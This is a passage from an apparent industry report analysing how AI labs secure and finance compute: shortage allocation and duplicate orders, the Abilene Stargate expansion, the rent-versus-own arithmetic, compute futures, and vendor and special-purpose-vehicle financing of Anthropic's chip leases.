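The simplest rule is first come, first served. It rewards companies that plan early, but also those that reserve a place before they know whether they need it. The 2023 grid reforms tried to fix this by giving priority to projects that can show they are ready. Chip buyers also gain from ordering early. Amazon's cloud business has arranged to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and about July 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter.

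A supplier can instead favour the customer that pays the most or the earliest. This helps companies with plenty of cash, though a strong credit rating can take the place of a deposit. Nvidia has given some customers with investment-grade ratings more time to pay for large orders shipped over several quarters. A younger company may have to pay a deposit for chips that Amazon or Microsoft can order on credit.

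Suppliers can also choose customers for strategic reasons. Nvidia calls itself "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud", but it has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs and gains if they do well. It also wants customers that won't switch to AMD's chips or design their own. When it announced a new inference system in August, it named Nebius as the first to receive it. These choices can make business sense, but a lab that depends on a supplier's goodwill has a less secure supply than one whose contract fixes quantities and dates.

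Suppliers may also cut every order by the same proportion, which gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's "growth doubling next year", presumably meaning that its revenue would double, but she expected supply to allow growth of only about 70%. If this year's sales are 100, customers want 200 and Nvidia can deliver 170, or 85% of what they want.

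A customer that needs 100 chips and expects to get 85% of its order might therefore ask for 118. But if every customer does the same, orders rise from 200 to 235 and Nvidia can fill only 72% of them. Each customer gets 85 chips, the same as if nobody had exaggerated. A customer that asks for only the 100 it needs gets 72, so none can safely be the first to order accurately, even though all would be at least as well off if everyone did.

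### Duplicate orders

Buyers can also place the same order with more than one supplier and cancel what they don't need. Suppose two cloud companies each need 100 racks of servers this year, and two server makers can each build 80. To be safe, each cloud company orders 100 racks from both makers.

| | Server maker X | Server maker Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's orders | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| B's orders | 100 | 100 | 200 |
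| All orders | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Racks each maker can build | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The cloud companies need 200 racks between them, so the real shortage is 40. The order books show a shortage of 240, six times as large. If each server maker divides its output evenly, A and B get 80 racks each. They would have got the same number if both had ordered 50 from each maker.

If both server makers treat every order as real demand and expand to 200 racks a year, they can build 400 between them. But A and B each take only 100 and cancel the rest, so half the capacity has no customer.

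Whether a second order makes sense for the buyer depends on what it loses by cancelling. Roughly, it pays to order twice when

D < r × L

where D is the money the buyer forfeits if it cancels, r the chance that the first order arrives too late and L the cost of going without. With a 30% chance of a late delivery that would cost $50 million, a buyer should be willing to forfeit up to $15 million for a second place in a queue. If cancelling instead meant paying the full price of the racks, say $400 million, it would order once. Firm take-or-pay contracts are therefore much better evidence of demand than reservations with small deposits.

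The networking company Cisco is a well-known example of the danger. Parts were scarce during the internet boom, and some customers ordered the same equipment from several suppliers. Cisco committed to buy components based on those orders. When demand collapsed in 2001, it wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory.

It is hard to tell how much duplication there is in today's AI orders. A lab looking for 500 megawatts might approach a hyperscaler and two neoclouds, and all three might include it in the forecasts they give Nvidia. Kress also noted that hyperscalers rent neocloud capacity to add to their own, so the same need could appear in the plans of both. But she said that every cloud Nvidia serves is using its chips fully, and Anthropic paid well above its usual rates for short-term compute in the third quarter. This is strong evidence of a shortage now, but weaker evidence about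 2028, when much of the capacity Nvidia is booking will arrive.

Nvidia's commitments may slow a correction. Its promises to buy parts for several years protect its suppliers if customers change their minds, and shift more of that risk to Nvidia.

### The Abilene expansion

The best-documented case of a buyer giving up future capacity comes from the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe is building eight data centres there for the cloud company Oracle, which supplies the capacity to OpenAI. The data centres will use about 1.2 gigawatts. The companies had discussed adding about 600 megawatts, which would have brought the campus close to 2 gigawatts, but they never finalised the lease.

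Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* and O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*, between them give the following sequence, all of it in March 2026:

- **6 March:** Bloomberg reports that Oracle and OpenAI have dropped the expansion. Reuters follows with its own report.
- **Over the next few days:** Bloomberg reports that Nvidia has paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and has approached Meta about leasing it. OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, says the company considered expanding but chose to put the capacity elsewhere.
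- **9 March:** Oracle calls the coverage "false and incorrect".
- **10 March:** Oracle adds that the site is on schedule and that claims of delay to its planned capacity are inaccurate.
- **27 March:** Crusoe announces that it will build two more data centres at Abilene, with a 900-megawatt power plant, for Microsoft.

Oracle's denial did not address the expansion lease. The company said that two buildings were already operating, that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep" and that it had completed the leasing for its wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, all of which could be true even if the expansion had been dropped. Ed Ludlow, a Bloomberg journalist, replied that the companies were not going ahead with the expansion lease, although the wider agreement remained on track. Katti's statement supports Bloomberg on the expansion. Oracle was right to object to any suggestion that the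 existing campus was in trouble, and it was particularly sensitive to such suggestions because shareholders were suing it over what it had disclosed about its data centres.

The reasons for dropping the expansion are less certain. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* relays Bloomberg's report that financing was difficult, power was late and OpenAI had changed its demand forecasts. Winter weather had also damaged relations with Crusoe by knocking out cooling equipment for several days. The Information, a technology publication, emphasized power, which wouldn't be ready for about a year. By then Nvidia would be shipping its newer Vera Rubin chips, while OpenAI would have been filling new buildings with Blackwell chips. These explanations are compatible, since a lender would also hesitate over a building that opens late with old chips. But OpenAI had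 an obvious interest in presenting the decision as a simple choice of location.

Meta's role is even less clear. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia encouraged Meta to lease the space from Crusoe, while TechRadar, citing Reuters, reported possible talks between Meta and OpenAI. Neither deal was confirmed. A screenshot of a supposed insider's post about the affair also circulated, but the post was fake.

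Nvidia's reported motive was to keep AMD's chips out of a campus already full of its own. This is plausible because the $150 million deposit was small compared with the potential revenue. Nvidia puts its potential revenue from a gigawatt of Blackwell systems at about $25 billion, so 600 megawatts would be worth up to $15 billion, or $24 billion with Vera Rubin. The deposit is 1% of the 600-megawatt figure for Blackwell and 0.6% of the one for Vera Rubin. It isn't clear whether Nvidia got the deposit back when Microsoft arrived.

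It is also unclear how closely Microsoft's project matches the one OpenAI dropped. O'Brien describes Microsoft as taking over a project OpenAI had declined. But the two new buildings add about 900 megawatts to the original eight, bringing the campus to 2.1 gigawatts, so Microsoft's project is either larger than the abandoned expansion or measured differently.

The announcement that Microsoft would build there came only three weeks after the first report that OpenAI had dropped the expansion. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI at the time, but it also develops and sells its own AI. A lab that gives up a booking during a shortage should expect a competitor to take it, and probably can't get it back if the lab's forecasts improve a few months later.

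Microsoft quickly obtained a site but not working chips, and it still had to wait for the buildings and the power plant. OpenAI still had other places to build. It already had more than half a dozen other US sites under development in March, and the Portsmouth capacity that Nvidia secured for it in August is about seven times as large as the expansion it gave up.

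## Renting, leasing or building

OpenAI could back out of the Abilene expansion because it had neither signed the lease nor bought the buildings. How a lab obtains compute largely determines how long it waits, how much it pays and what it can back out of later. It can rent machines for a few weeks or months, sign a cloud contract for several years, lease chips and install them in a leased building, or own both the chips and the building.

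| | Short-term rental | Multi-year cloud contract | Leased chips in a leased building | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days or weeks, if a supplier has spare machines | Weeks for existing capacity, a year or more for new | One to three years for a new building | Usually the slowest, because the buyer must also find land and power |
| **Cost** | High per hour in a shortage, but nothing for idle time | Includes the supplier's profit | Saves the cloud company's profit, but the lab pays rent, interest and power separately | Lowest if the chips stay busy for years |
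| **Control** | The lab takes what is available | The supplier runs the site, and the contract fixes the hardware | The lab chooses the chips and partners run the site | The owner decides everything |
| **Who loses if chips age quickly** | The supplier | The lab until the contract ends, then the supplier | The lab during the lease, then the lessor unless the lab has guaranteed the chips' value | The owner |
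| **Way out** | Stop renting | Wait for the end, or for a serious breach by the supplier | Sublet if the leases allow it, otherwise keep paying | Sell the equipment or rent it out |

### What a year of compute costs

An owner pays for chips once and uses them for years. To compare that with a rent, one can spread the price over the chips' useful life:

yearly cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + running costs

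K is the purchase price, n is the useful life in years, and r is the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect. The first part of the formula works like a mortgage, with equal payments that cover the price and the interest. Running costs include power, the building, staff and repairs. The formula assumes that the chips are worth nothing after n years.

The next table assumes a purchase price of 100, running costs of 10 a year, and a short-term rental price of 60 for a full year. It also assumes that a renter pays only for the hours it uses.

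| Useful life | Cost of capital | Yearly cost of the chips | With running costs | Use at which owning beats renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6% | 23.7 | 33.7 | 56% |
| 5 years | 12% | 27.7 | 37.7 | 63% |
| 3 years | 6% | 37.4 | 47.4 | 79% |

Doubling the cost of capital from 6% to 12% raises the annual cost of the chips by 17%, while cutting their useful life from five years to three raises it by 58%. A lab that borrows at 12% and uses its chips for five years therefore pays less per year than a rival that borrows at 6% and replaces them after three.

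Interest rates matter more for buildings than for chips, because interest has much longer to accumulate. A building that costs 100 and lasts 20 years costs 8.7 a year at 6% interest and 13.4 at 12%, an increase of 54%. A young lab with expensive capital therefore has a good reason to let someone else own the building, but less reason to do so with the chips.

The last column of the table is the yearly cost divided by utilisation, the share of time the chips do useful work. An owner that pays 33.7 a year and uses its chips half the time pays 67.4 for each full year of work, more than the rental price of 60. Owning and renting cost the same at 56% utilisation.

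This test applies only to rentals that a lab can stop paying for when it doesn't need the chips. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab pays for idle chips just as an owner does, so it can directly compare the yearly prices of renting and owning.

The formula also shows how much of the risk a supplier keeps. Suppose it buys chips for 100, expects them to last five years and rents them out for 23.7 a year plus running costs. Under a three-year contract, the supplier still has 43.5 to recover when the contract ends. A five-year contract leaves it nothing to recover, so the customer takes on almost all the risk that the chips become outdated.

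A flat price hides part of this risk, because market rents usually fall as chips age. If rents fell by 20% a year, an owner without a long contract would need to charge 34.4 in the first year to break even at 6%, and would be charging only 14.1 by the fifth. A customer that signed for five years at 23.7 would pay less than the market rate at first and far more later. It would most want to leave in those later years, when losing it would hurt the supplier most.

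### How long accelerators last

A chip's useful life often ends before the chip breaks. If a site has limited power and newer chips do more work with it, the operator may replace machines that still run. A chip shortage keeps older chips in use longer, because customers will pay for them when they can't get anything else. Power and chips are both scarce now, so how long a chip stays useful depends partly on which shortage eases first.

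Company accounts suggest that servers last five or six years. Since 2023, Google's parent, Alphabet, has spread the cost of its servers over six years. In 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the figure for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was changing quickly. These estimates cover ordinary servers as well as AI machines, and a longer estimated life raises a company's reported profit. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry objected that such long lives make little sense for chips with a product cycle of two to three years.

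The rental market offers some evidence against Burry's view. The data company Silicon Data publishes daily rental prices for Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200, according to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so customers are still renting a six-year-old design. Silicon Data also publishes forward prices, which estimate rental costs up to 36 months ahead.

Five years of service therefore looks realistic. But an old chip can be rented out and still earn too little to justify its original price, and all of this evidence comes from a period when chips were scarce. A lab that plans on five years is also assuming that old chips will still be worth powering once supply catches up with demand.

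### What rentals cost now

According to the investment research firm 22V Research (2026), Nscale and Lambda have recently rented out Vera Rubin systems for about $16 million per megawatt per year, while a powered shell (a building with an electricity supply but no computers) rents for about $2 million.

Nvidia estimates that it earns $40 billion from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, which implies a rough purchase price of $40 million per megawatt. Spread over five years at 6%, the equipment costs $9.5 million a year. A powered shell adds $2 million, and electricity at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour adds about $0.6 million. The total is $12.1 million per megawatt per year, about a quarter less than renting.

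If the equipment lasts only three years, the total rises to $17.6 million and renting is cheaper. Renting and owning cost the same if the equipment lasts about 3.4 years at 6%, or about 3.9 years at 12%. The calculation leaves out staff, repairs and equipment from other manufacturers, so an owner probably needs its chips to last somewhat longer to break even. Still, the choice between renting and owning depends heavily on whether Burry's or Alphabet's estimate of useful life is right.

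Prices per chip show how much a lab will pay to get compute quickly. Nvidia's figures for the Portsmouth campus imply about 353 GPUs per megawatt, so at $16 million per megawatt a year, a Vera Rubin GPU rents for about $5.17 an hour. Anthropic's June price from SpaceX worked out to $5.27 an hour for older chips.

The rate Anthropic paid for old chips was therefore about the same as the current rate for new ones. In return, it got chips that were already installed and a contract it could leave within months. The comparison is approximate because the prices come from different months and include different services.

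### Whether a lab can hedge with compute futures

A future is a tradable contract whose value follows a published price. A company that will need to rent chips next year can buy futures now. If rents rise, it makes money on the futures, which helps pay the higher bill. If rents fall, it loses money on the futures but pays less to rent the chips.

CME Group (2026), which runs some of the largest futures exchanges, announced in August that it planned to launch two compute futures contracts on 5 October. They would track Silicon Data's indexes of hourly rents for the H100 and B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, about what one chip provides in a month.

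Suppose a lab expects to rent 1,000 B200s in June and buys 1,000 June contracts at $4 an hour. If the index rises to $6, the lab gains $1.46 million on the contracts. If its supplier also charges $6, that gain covers the whole increase in rent. But if the supplier charges $6.50, the lab is $365,000 short.

Mismatches like this are likely. Rents vary by chip, location and contract terms, and companies negotiate many large deals privately, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's computing capacity by the end of the decade, and an index of Nvidia rents may not closely track the cost of those chips.

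Compute futures also lack a mechanism that keeps many other futures close to current prices. If oil for delivery in six months is much more expensive than oil today, a trader can buy some now, store it and deliver it later. Nobody can store an unused GPU-hour, so, as 杨 points out, the usual pricing rules for commodity futures don't directly apply. The price of a compute future depends mainly on what traders expect, which may make it a less reliable guide for planning.

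A lab with a long fixed-price contract has the opposite problem, since it overpays if market rents fall. It could sell futures to offset that loss. But if rents rose instead, it would have to pay cash on the futures, and it could turn the gain on its contract into cash only by reselling the compute.

The size of the labs' contracts is another obstacle. Anthropic would need 3.9 million futures to cover the 325,000 GPUs in its June deal with SpaceX for one year. Buying that many in a new market would probably push up the price.

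CME also missed its launch date. On 19 August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, asked for public comment on compute derivatives (Reuters, *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows*, 2026). Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* then reported that CME wouldn't have approval by early October. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues".

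Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, had complained in August that Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

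So a lab may be able to place a small hedge now, but probably not one large enough to matter for a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. Trading may also split among several contracts, because CME, Architect and ICE, another exchange company, are developing rival products on different benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Most futures of this kind pay out in money, which doesn't help a lab that can't find chips at any price.

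### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct combines leased chips with sites that outside partners supply and operate. The first of these facilities opened in 2026.

Anthropic owns little of the compute it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

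Anthropic avoids a cloud company's profit margin by leasing directly, but it takes on costs and risks that a cloud company would normally manage. Some of its power and data-centre agreements combine take-or-pay payments with annual price rises, and partners can pass on fuel costs without a cap. If prices rose 2% a year, a payment would be 46% higher in year 20 than in year one. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's contract to buy power, and has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause.

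The different lengths of the leases create a further problem. A building with a 20-year power agreement needs four sets of chips if each set stays for five years. Anthropic can choose better hardware each time, which is an advantage over a long contract for one type of chip. But if it needs less compute after the first five years, it will still owe 15 years of payments for the site after returning the chips.

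Using several kinds of chip also requires special software. Forlini describes a system, which Anthropic spent years building, that assigns jobs to chips from its different suppliers. A lab without such a system would benefit less from being able to choose hardware every five years, because its models might run well on only one kind of chip.

### The Broadcom lease

The largest equipment lease is with Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and supplies finished systems. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the machines for five years and owes a quarterly fee. The contracts filed with the prospectus let Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of the fees with interest-bearing notes instead of cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic removed the price of each pod, a large group of linked chips, from the public version.

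Forlini put the rent over five years at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. The other reported figure for the lease, $161.2 billion, most likely includes interest. It is $36.0 billion, or 29%, higher.

The cost formula supports this explanation. With K at $125.2 billion, r at 9% and n at five years, the payments come to $32.2 billion a year, or $160.9 billion in all, which is within 0.2% of the larger figure of $161.2 billion. If Anthropic makes equal payments every quarter, the larger figure implies a rate closer to 10%. Both rates are plausible, given that the notes normally carry 9%. However, the arithmetic can't rule out that the larger figure includes extra equipment instead.

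Adding the notes to either total would count part of the rent twice, because the notes only postpone it. Anthropic will, however, pay extra interest on whatever it postpones.

Broadcom disclosed that it would supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. This adds to the gigawatt that Google agreed to provide in 2025. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, called the deal with Google and Broadcom "our most significant compute commitment to date" when Anthropic (2026) announced it.

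If the lease covers those 3.5 gigawatts, the rent before interest is about $35.8 billion per gigawatt. This is close to the $34.5 billion that investors have committed to finance a little over a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic, according to the research group Epoch AI. So the rent seems to cover roughly the full price of the machines within five years. Anthropic would then carry nearly all the risk that the chips become outdated during the lease, and the lessor would keep any value they had left afterwards.

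On the same assumption, the rent with interest comes to $9.2 million per megawatt per year. A powered shell and electricity add $2.6 million, for a total of $11.8 million, about a quarter less than the $16 million for rented Vera Rubin systems. Operating costs would narrow the difference, and a megawatt of TPUs may do either more or less work than a megawatt of Nvidia's chips. Still, the saving is probably large enough to explain why Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending.

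Direct contracting reduces Anthropic's dependence on its rivals' clouds more than its dependence on their technology. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, designs the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, so it still influences what a large part of Anthropic's future capacity can do.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta own much of their capacity. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025 and Meta about $72 billion, mostly on servers, data centres and networking. Both could pay for much of this from their advertising profits. They also have a lower cost of capital than a young lab, which helps most with buildings and other long-lived assets.

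Their greater advantage in chips may be that they have more uses for old ones. Google can move ageing accelerators from training Gemini to search, advertising or YouTube, or rent them to cloud customers. Meta can use its own to rank posts and advertisements. This raises both utilisation and useful life in the cost formula. A lab whose only product is its latest model has fewer uses for old hardware, though it can still run some smaller models and experiments on it.

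Owning also means Google and Meta bear the loss if they build too much. Neither relies entirely on capacity it owns. Meta also rents from CoreWeave, which lets it add capacity sooner than it could by building and leaves CoreWeave with the equipment when the contract ends.

### SpaceXAI becomes a landlord

xAI, now SpaceXAI, built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. In 2024 it moved into an empty factory and, by its own account, had 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days. Construction can therefore be fast when a company uses an existing building and brings in its own generators. SpaceX later acquired xAI, and in May 2026 it began renting capacity at Colossus to Anthropic.

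The rent is high compared with what the chips probably cost. Anthropic's June price comes to about $46,200 per GPU per year. If each GPU, with its share of the servers, networking and building, had cost $60,000, SpaceX would need $16,600 a year on top of running costs to recover that over five years at 12%. Even if the chips lasted only three years, it would need about $25,000 a year on the same basis.

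That margin would make renting out chips attractive to any owner that wasn't getting more value from using them itself. The deal suggests that SpaceX expected more from Anthropic's rent than from using the chips for Grok, at least for a while. If that changes, SpaceX can end the deal at short notice and take the chips back.

An owner can switch freely between using its capacity and renting it out, which makes overbuilding less dangerous while compute is scarce.

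The deal led the financial data firm PitchBook to raise its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reasoned that a contracted price is easier to analyse than changing market rents, but noted that the supplier is a direct competitor. The new score looks too generous because the competitor can cancel the contract.

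## Who finances the capacity and on what terms

Someone has to pay for the chips and buildings before a lab starts paying rent. The firms that supply computing capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI often borrow from banks, insurers and bond investors. Some of these suppliers also lend to the labs or buy their shares.

### How a contract becomes a loan

Once a customer has promised to rent the chips or the building, lenders usually make the loan to a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to own one set of assets and owe the debt that paid for them.

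1. The tenant signs a contract that obliges it to pay for several years.
2. A sponsor, such as an investment firm or neocloud, sets up the vehicle and puts in some equity, which takes the first losses.
3. Lenders promise the rest of the money. The vehicle draws it as the chips arrive or the building goes up.
4. The vehicle pledges its assets to the lenders, including the tenant's contract and the bank account that receives the rent.
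5. The tenant's rent covers running costs first, then the senior lenders, then the junior ones. The owner gets whatever is left.
6. If lenders doubt the tenant, a stronger company may promise to cover some of their losses.

The sponsor's other creditors generally can't claim the vehicle's chips if the sponsor goes bankrupt. If the vehicle fails, its lenders usually can't pursue the sponsor for more than it invested or guaranteed.

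The loan also comes with covenants, conditions the borrower must meet. A common one sets a minimum coverage ratio, which is the cash available in a period divided by the fixed payments due in that period. A vehicle that collects $30 million in rent and spends $6 million on running costs has $24 million left to pay lenders. If it owes them $20 million, its ratio is 1.2. If the ratio falls below the agreed level, lenders can often keep the cash that would have gone to the owner.

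Lenders care about the tenant's credit because selling the used chips may not repay the loan. Suppose a vehicle borrows $100 million at 6% and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. After two years it still owes $63.5 million. If the tenant then stops paying and the chips sell for $40 million, the lenders lose $23.5 million. A frontier lab is most likely to stop paying when demand for AI is weak, which is when used chips would be cheapest.

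### CoreWeave's loan for an OpenAI contract

In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged to borrow up to $2.6 billion through a subsidiary to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. According to its filings, the interest rate was about 8.3% at the time, 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans. Its first large chip-backed loan, $2.3 billion in 2023, had a rate 9.62 points above SOFR. The gap probably narrowed partly because lenders had become more familiar with chips as collateral.

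The covenants on the 2025 loan set a minimum cash balance and tested the coverage ratio and how much of the expected contract revenue had come in. At the end of 2025, after delays at a site being built by another company, CoreWeave's lenders agreed to temporarily relax the cash requirement and postpone the tests. A construction delay can therefore strain a loan even when the tenant is financially healthy, because the tenant normally doesn't pay for capacity it hasn't received.

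### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Meta's Hyperion data centre campus in Louisiana shows how a rich tenant can support a financing vehicle's debt without owing it directly. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The companies expected the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment to cost about $27 billion. A vehicle set up for the project sold bonds worth roughly that amount, which pay 6.58% and mature in 2049.

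Meta agreed to rent the whole campus, but only for four years at first, with options to extend. To protect the bondholders if it leaves, Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. In simplified form, if the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta owes

payment = the smaller of C and (G − V)

where G is the guaranteed value, V the market value and C a cap on the payment. If G is $20 billion and V is $14 billion, Meta owes $6 billion. With a cap of $5 billion, it would pay $5 billion and leave the venture $1 billion short.

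Meta can leave early, but it may have to cover much of the resulting loss. The option to leave is valuable if another company would rent the campus at a good price. If nobody else wants it, Meta is much closer to the position of a tenant with a long lease.

According to 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, the guarantee let the bonds trade in line with Meta's own corporate debt. At first they carried a somewhat higher interest rate. Meta sold its own long-term bonds the same month at a rate close to a percentage point lower. Investors may have wanted extra interest because of the cap and the complicated structure.

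Vehicles can also keep debt off a tenant's balance sheet. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, US accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it both directs the vehicle's most important activities and has a significant share in its losses or gains. A tenant that doesn't meet both conditions leaves the debt out. It must still record its lease payments as a liability once the lease begins, but a short initial lease keeps that liability small.

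### The vehicles that buy chips for Anthropic

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed financing for a vehicle that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. 董, citing Bloomberg, gave the terms:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
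| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. Buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, an Apollo insurance business that needs safe long-term income to pay its policyholders. Another Apollo business provided the equity and owns the vehicle. Equity is only about 2% of the total, so it gives the lenders little protection.

The main protection for holders of the A1 and A2 notes is Broadcom's promise to cover any shortfall if Anthropic stops paying rent and the vehicle has to sell the chips. 李 points out in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* that the notes' credit quality therefore depends on Broadcom rather than Anthropic. The deal's term for this promise is "residual value support", but it covers another company's default, unlike Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, which covers Meta's own departure.

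The A2 notes cost 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, which saves $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise probably accounts for much of the difference, although B noteholders also want more interest because they get paid later.

The interest rates in these deals depend on which company lenders rely on for repayment. Debt that depended heavily on OpenAI or Anthropic cost more than 8%, while debt backed by Meta or Broadcom cost 5.75% to 6.58%. The loans differ in length and date, so the comparison is rough. But the two kinds of TPU note financed the same chips, leased to the same tenant, and one kind's rate was almost 50% higher than the other's.

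Broadcom (2026) disclosed in a quarterly report that its promise could cost it at most $29 billion. The exposure grows as the vehicle installs machines and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of A1 and A2 notes, probably because Anthropic will have paid some rent before the last machines arrive. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can reduce its loss by taking over the lease or selling the machines. Cape Fear Advisors notes that none of the companies' filings gives a resale value for the chips, so Broadcom's likely loss is hard to estimate.

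A second vehicle followed in October. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a $63 billion transaction to buy accelerators and networking equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The lenders fall into two groups, and Broadcom's support equals the amount owed to the first group, which the announcement didn't give. If the proportions match those of the first vehicle, Broadcom is supporting about $54 billion more, for a total of around $83 billion. Broadcom's own debt was $66.7 billion in May.

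Broadcom's ability to keep its promise also depends partly on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Broadcom equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders just as it lost a major customer. The equivalent figure is only 1.5% for Amazon, but about 23 times annual revenue for the much smaller Nscale. Lenders would be safer with a guarantee from a company whose own business depended less on the tenant.

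Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028 through many more such deals, and Telecompaper's *Broadcom attracts USD 35 billion funding to advance 20 GW data centre* names OpenAI as another intended customer. The first $35 billion covers a little over a gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts could cost nearly $700 billion.

Data centre leases can have similar support. The developer TeraWulf has leased a site in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for about $19 billion over 20 years. According to Cape Fear Advisors, TeraWulf expects "an investment-grade credit" to support the payments but did not name the company that would provide it.

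### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly through vendor financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money or credit to buy the supplier's own goods. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its chip rent by issuing notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found that the agreement, which took effect on 31 March 2026, bars Broadcom from paying out any of the $42 billion in cash. So Anthropic can't use it for salaries or another supplier's chips.

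Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest a year. Those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it, so a note of P grows after n years to

debt = P × (1 + r/4)^(4n)

where r is the yearly rate. The table shows what Anthropic would owe on a $1 billion note if it repaid nothing in the meantime.

| | 9% | 13% |
|---|---|---|
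| After one year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| After three years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| After five years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

Anthropic would probably issue the notes gradually as rent fell due. If it issued $2.1 billion at the end of each quarter for five years, it would reach the $42 billion limit. At 9% interest, it would then owe about $52 billion, so postponing the rent would have cost it about $10 billion.

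The 9% rate is slightly higher than the 8.5% on the vehicle's B notes, which also lack Broadcom's support, so Broadcom doesn't seem to be lending on especially generous terms. It may also get shares, because the notes can convert into Anthropic stock, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Conversion would spare Anthropic from repaying the debt in cash but would reduce other shareholders' stakes.

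Anthropic didn't expect to sell any notes before its shares began trading, so for now they are mainly a reserve. That reserve may be least useful when Anthropic needs it most, because KSL reported that certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once while limiting Anthropic's ability to pay for it with the notes. Anthropic also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April and may have to add more.

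Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom has potential conflicts of interest as both its supplier and its lender. For example, a supplier may encourage a customer to lease too many chips, while a lender would want the customer to be more careful. Broadcom can reduce its own risk by passing some of the lending to a financing partner.

### Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more. Zinner reported that Anthropic can request the additional money until December 2030 if it meets conditions tied to certain compute contracts with other companies and targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic has met such targets before, but Google can defer the money tied to them if Anthropic misses one. The amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google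 uses its option to buy shares alongside Anthropic's public offering.

Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in April and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. The additional money becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon.

Google's revenue targets reward Anthropic for finding paying customers, but they could also cut off money during a slump. Amazon's milestones reward Anthropic for using more of Amazon's capacity, which may or may not bring in customers. Critics therefore have a better case against Amazon's $15 billion than against Google's $20 billion. The targets are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

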